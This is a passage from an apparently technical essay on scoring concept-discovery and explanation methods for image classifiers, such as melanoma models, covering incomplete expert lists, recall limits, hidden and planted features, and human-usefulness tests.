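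The coin gives the best score in the table. With it, three of the six unlisted concepts get credit on average, though only two deserve it. She should also check that the matched features appear in the images, since a match with a feature that no image shows must be false.

With 60 matched concepts instead of six, she could check 20 at random. If five of those failed, she would estimate that 15 of the 60 were wrong, though the true number could plausibly be from about 7 to 28.

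Benchmarks for text have the same weakness. For its error analysis, *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reviewed predictions first counted as false positives and added the correct ones to an incomplete list of biological concepts. This method cannot detect wrong answers already on the list, or missing answers that no system proposed.

Adding the two valid cues to the key would mean scoring the method against a key built partly from its own output. Recall in the third row would rise to 8/10, but a valid sign that the method missed and nobody else suspected would still be absent from the key. **Pooling** reduces this problem. *CUICurate* (2026), which compiles sets of medical codes, merged the candidates from several retrieval methods and had two clinicians judge them all. For skin images, the pool could hold concepts from several discovery methods and some random ones, shuffled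 so that the judges don't know which method produced each concept or whether it matched the list. Judging a pool takes more work, and a later method may return a valid concept that was never in it.

The table also counts the three shortcuts as mistakes, but they are correct answers if the aim is to report what the classifier uses. If interventions showed that the classifier uses every returned concept except the one unlisted artefact, precision by this standard would be 11/12, or 0.92. Critics who care about faithfulness would want this figure, while a researcher looking for new signs of melanoma would want the precision that counts shortcuts as mistakes. Publishing the counts for each kind of concept is therefore better than merging them into one corrected F1.

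A researcher who only wants to rank two methods may not need to correct for an imperfect standard, unless one method tends to make the same errors as the standard and the other does not. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased in that case, but otherwise an imperfect standard did fairly little harm. The case is common in concept discovery. For example, a method that translates a network's activity into dermatologists' vocabulary shares the omissions of their lists, but a sparse autoencoder need not.

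### Counting recall and leaving unlisted concepts unscored

The simplest alternative is to reward a method for the listed features it finds and ignore everything else it returns. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that collect facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers, uses recall as its main score partly because its answer key is incomplete, which makes counts of false positives unreliable. A missed fact also creates more work for the human curators than a wrong one, because they have to search the literature again to find it, while they can filter out wrong suggestions.

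A method could score well by returning everything, because an autoencoder with thousands of items will probably contain something that resembles almost any feature. *From Research Questions to Columns* (2026), which tests searches for relevant columns in survey data, prevents this by limiting how many columns a system may return. If the answer key has *R* entries, the limits are *R*, 2*R* and 5*R*, and the benchmark reports recall at each. With eight features present in the melanoma images, the limits would be 8, 16 and 40 concepts.

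A tight limit on the number of concepts partly restores the penalty for finding signs that aren't on the list. With a limit of eight, the invented method has to drop four of its 12 concepts, and its recall stays at 0.75 only if all four are unlisted. A looser limit is fairer to new signs but makes high recall easier to reach by chance, so random concepts should go through the same procedure for comparison.

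People who regard the list as a correct but incomplete answer key should find this score acceptable, and so should those hoping for discoveries, if the budget is generous. It does not answer the critics, because a language model could get full recall by reciting the seven-point checklist. That model would get the same recall for a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, so running that control would reveal the recitation.

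### Weighting features by agreement

Another proposal is to weight each feature by how well experts agree on it. Researchers do not seem to have tested this on concept discovery, but figures from Carrera and colleagues illustrate its effect. Their agreement values were 0.43 for architectural disorder, 0.34 for the veil, 0.21 for an atypical network, 0.16 for shiny white structures and 0.11 for regression, which add up to 1.25. A method that finds only the disorder and the veil has an ordinary recall of 2/5, or 0.40, but a weighted recall of 0.77/1.25, or 0.62. For a method that finds only the other three, weighting lowers recall from 0.60 to 0.38, which reverses the ranking of the two methods.

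Such weights limit the damage from noisy labels, but they also give the least credit for features that experts find difficult, where a machine might help most. A method can also easily inflate its score by concentrating on broad, reliably labelled properties, such as whether any pigment network is present.

Dividing each score by its ceiling is often better. If a veil concept correlates at 0.50 with one dermatologist's labels, and a perfect detector could reach only 0.58, the corrected value is about 0.86. The feature keeps its full weight, and the correction removes only the shortfall caused by the rater. For features with very low agreement, though, the division also magnifies chance variation. Both approaches need several raters on the same images, which is expensive. They improve the answer key for people who already accept it, but they don't address unlisted cues or faithfulness.

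### Hiding known features

A direct test of discovery is to withhold features that experts know and see whether the method finds them again. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this "controlled rediscovery". The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, without labels, on the activity of DINOv3, a general image network. They then used labels from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with every object outlined, to find the single autoencoder unit that best predicted each kind of object, and tested that unit on separate images.

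The autoencoders recovered the objects better than two older methods did, but all of them reconstructed the network's activity about equally well, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the difference. The best candidate for "person" from k-means clustering responded to roads. The best candidate for "toilet" from principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, had no obvious meaning.

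The researchers used the hidden labels to select the best item. Someone looking for an unknown sign has no labels and must notice the right item among thousands. The test therefore shows that the method can represent a hidden feature, but not that anyone would have found it without them. A harder test would give specialists a fixed number of items to inspect, ranked without the labels, and count the hidden features they recognise.

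If a method has a fixed vocabulary, a researcher can hide a feature by deleting its name. For example, they could remove "clear cytoplasm" from the 989 terms in Lazard and colleagues' bank and see whether the method still described the cells recognisably. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) shows how this can go wrong. Its system looks for concepts missing from a bird list by searching for words that improve the approximation of the original model. For the yellow-breasted chat, its first suggestions included "tree", which may have been in the photograph, and "melodious song". A photograph cannot show a song, so that phrase must have come from what language models associate with the species.

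For people who want discoveries, hidden-feature tests are more suitable than ordinary recall, and they keep the defenders' rule that a method should prove itself on known signs. The labels already exist, so the main difficulty is making sure they are hidden from the model. A pretrained vision-language model was probably trained on text about every sign on the melanoma checklists, and it retains that information even when a sign's name is deleted from a list.

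### Planting features in artificial images

Researchers can avoid incomplete lists by making the images themselves. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) invented 50 bird species, each a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, and generated 50,500 pictures of them. They can redraw any picture with one part missing and measure how far the network's score for the species falls. Some training pictures also lacked parts, so a picture of a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

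Even here, the list of parts doesn't show which ones a network uses. If only one species has a certain beak together with a certain tail, a network can identify it from those two parts and ignore the rest. Hesse and colleagues therefore work out every set of parts that would be enough to identify the species, and compare the explanation with the set it overlaps most. They also treat the effect of removing a part from the picture as the ground truth for how much that part matters to the network.

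An explanation that marked the whole bird and its background would pass most tests of completeness. To prevent this, FunnyBirds subtracts credit for marking parts or background objects whose removal lowers the network's class score by less than 5%. The paper tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Most were better at finding the parts that mattered than at ranking them by importance, and how the methods compared with each other varied between networks. The paper also examined ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by pairing a patch of the image with a similar patch from a training image. Only 510 of 1,000 such pairs showed the same part of the bird.

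Newer benchmarks plant more complicated ground truths. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses 16 abstract patterns and six rules, each of which mentions eight patterns and requires four of them to be absent. The benchmark can therefore test whether a method reports missing patterns, which many discovery methods cannot do. In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026), an automated system looked for eight planted regularities, such as objects being red more often in autumn, and recovered three in 100 rounds. The researchers concluded that the system had more trouble confirming visual ideas statistically than proposing ideas.

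*Measuring What Matters* tested a deliberately incomplete concept list. Its images show cartoon robots of two types, which differ in several body parts, including whether the feet are pointed or flat. There are ten foot designs, but the training sample contained only six, and the list named only those six. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four. With every listed concept corrected by hand, a bottleneck model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. When the list instead named the general shape of the foot, the figures were 91% and 93%. This directly measures how much the incomplete list reduced accuracy, which nobody can do for melanoma.

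Three other designs let extra image information bypass the list, but none made up for the missing concept. In one of them, a separate classifier could decode the shape of the unseen feet from the model's activity with 99% accuracy, yet the model made little use of that information. A recall score based on decoding would have counted the foot shape as found.

Planted features come closest to satisfying all three camps. The answer key is correct, and interventions show what the network uses. Researchers can deliberately leave a valid cue off the list to see whether a method finds it, and can plant a shortcut beside it. Generating images takes little work once the software exists. But the ground truth covers only cartoon images. A method can do well on them because it suits clean, separate parts, then fail on a faint haze that merges into the surrounding skin. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations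 for Neural Networks* notes a similar limit for an earlier artificial collection, which could test only the concepts and models it contained. Hesse and colleagues recommend using natural images as well.

### Scoring by what people can do

If explanations are for people, researchers can measure whether people do better with them, without using the list. In one such test, participants see a classifier's answers with explanations, then predict its answers on new images. This is close to what the critics of plausibility want, because an explanation that misdescribes the classifier should lead to wrong predictions. The new images need to include many that the classifier gets wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, a dermatologist who ignores the explanations and diagnoses every image correctly will predict 90% of its answers.

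The other version tests whether people **diagnose better**, as the students did after their lecturer told them to look at the skin around the lesion. It suits people looking for new signs, since a valid sign should help whether or not it is on a list. The same concept can pass one test and fail the other. Knowing that a classifier responds to surgical ink helps people predict its output, but a student who learned to diagnose melanoma by the ink would get worse at diagnosis.

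*Measuring What Matters* defines a score of the second kind, called gain, as the accuracy of a bottleneck model after someone has corrected its concepts, minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. The experts in its tests were simulated, but the results show how much gain depends on the corrector's accuracy. With the complete list, the ordinary network was right about 88% of the time, and the bottleneck model reached 92.0% when every correction was right. When the corrector was right about each concept only 80% of the time, the model reached 88.6% with at most one correction per robot, and 86.0% when the corrector went through all the concepts.

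A language model that was also right about 80% of the time recovered only 11% of the gain available from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. So two groups of dermatologists with the same overall accuracy could give the same explanations very different scores.

Studies with real people are slow and expensive, and they need a comparison group that sees the same images without explanations. Hesse and colleagues add that people bring their own biases and cannot directly judge whether an explanation accurately describes a complex network. An automatic test can sometimes replace these studies, since one with human participants had reached a conclusion similar to the automatic test's about ProtoPNet's mismatched patches.

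A method can also raise a usefulness score without explaining anything. A concept labelled "typical melanoma appearance" reveals the classifier's answer, so participants will predict it easily. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of highlighted words and punctuation would improve people's decisions in the same way. Researchers can guard against the first problem by removing diagnoses from concept names, as Lazard and colleagues did. They can guard against the second by testing people on new images with the explanations switched off, so that any remaining improvement must come from what people have learned.
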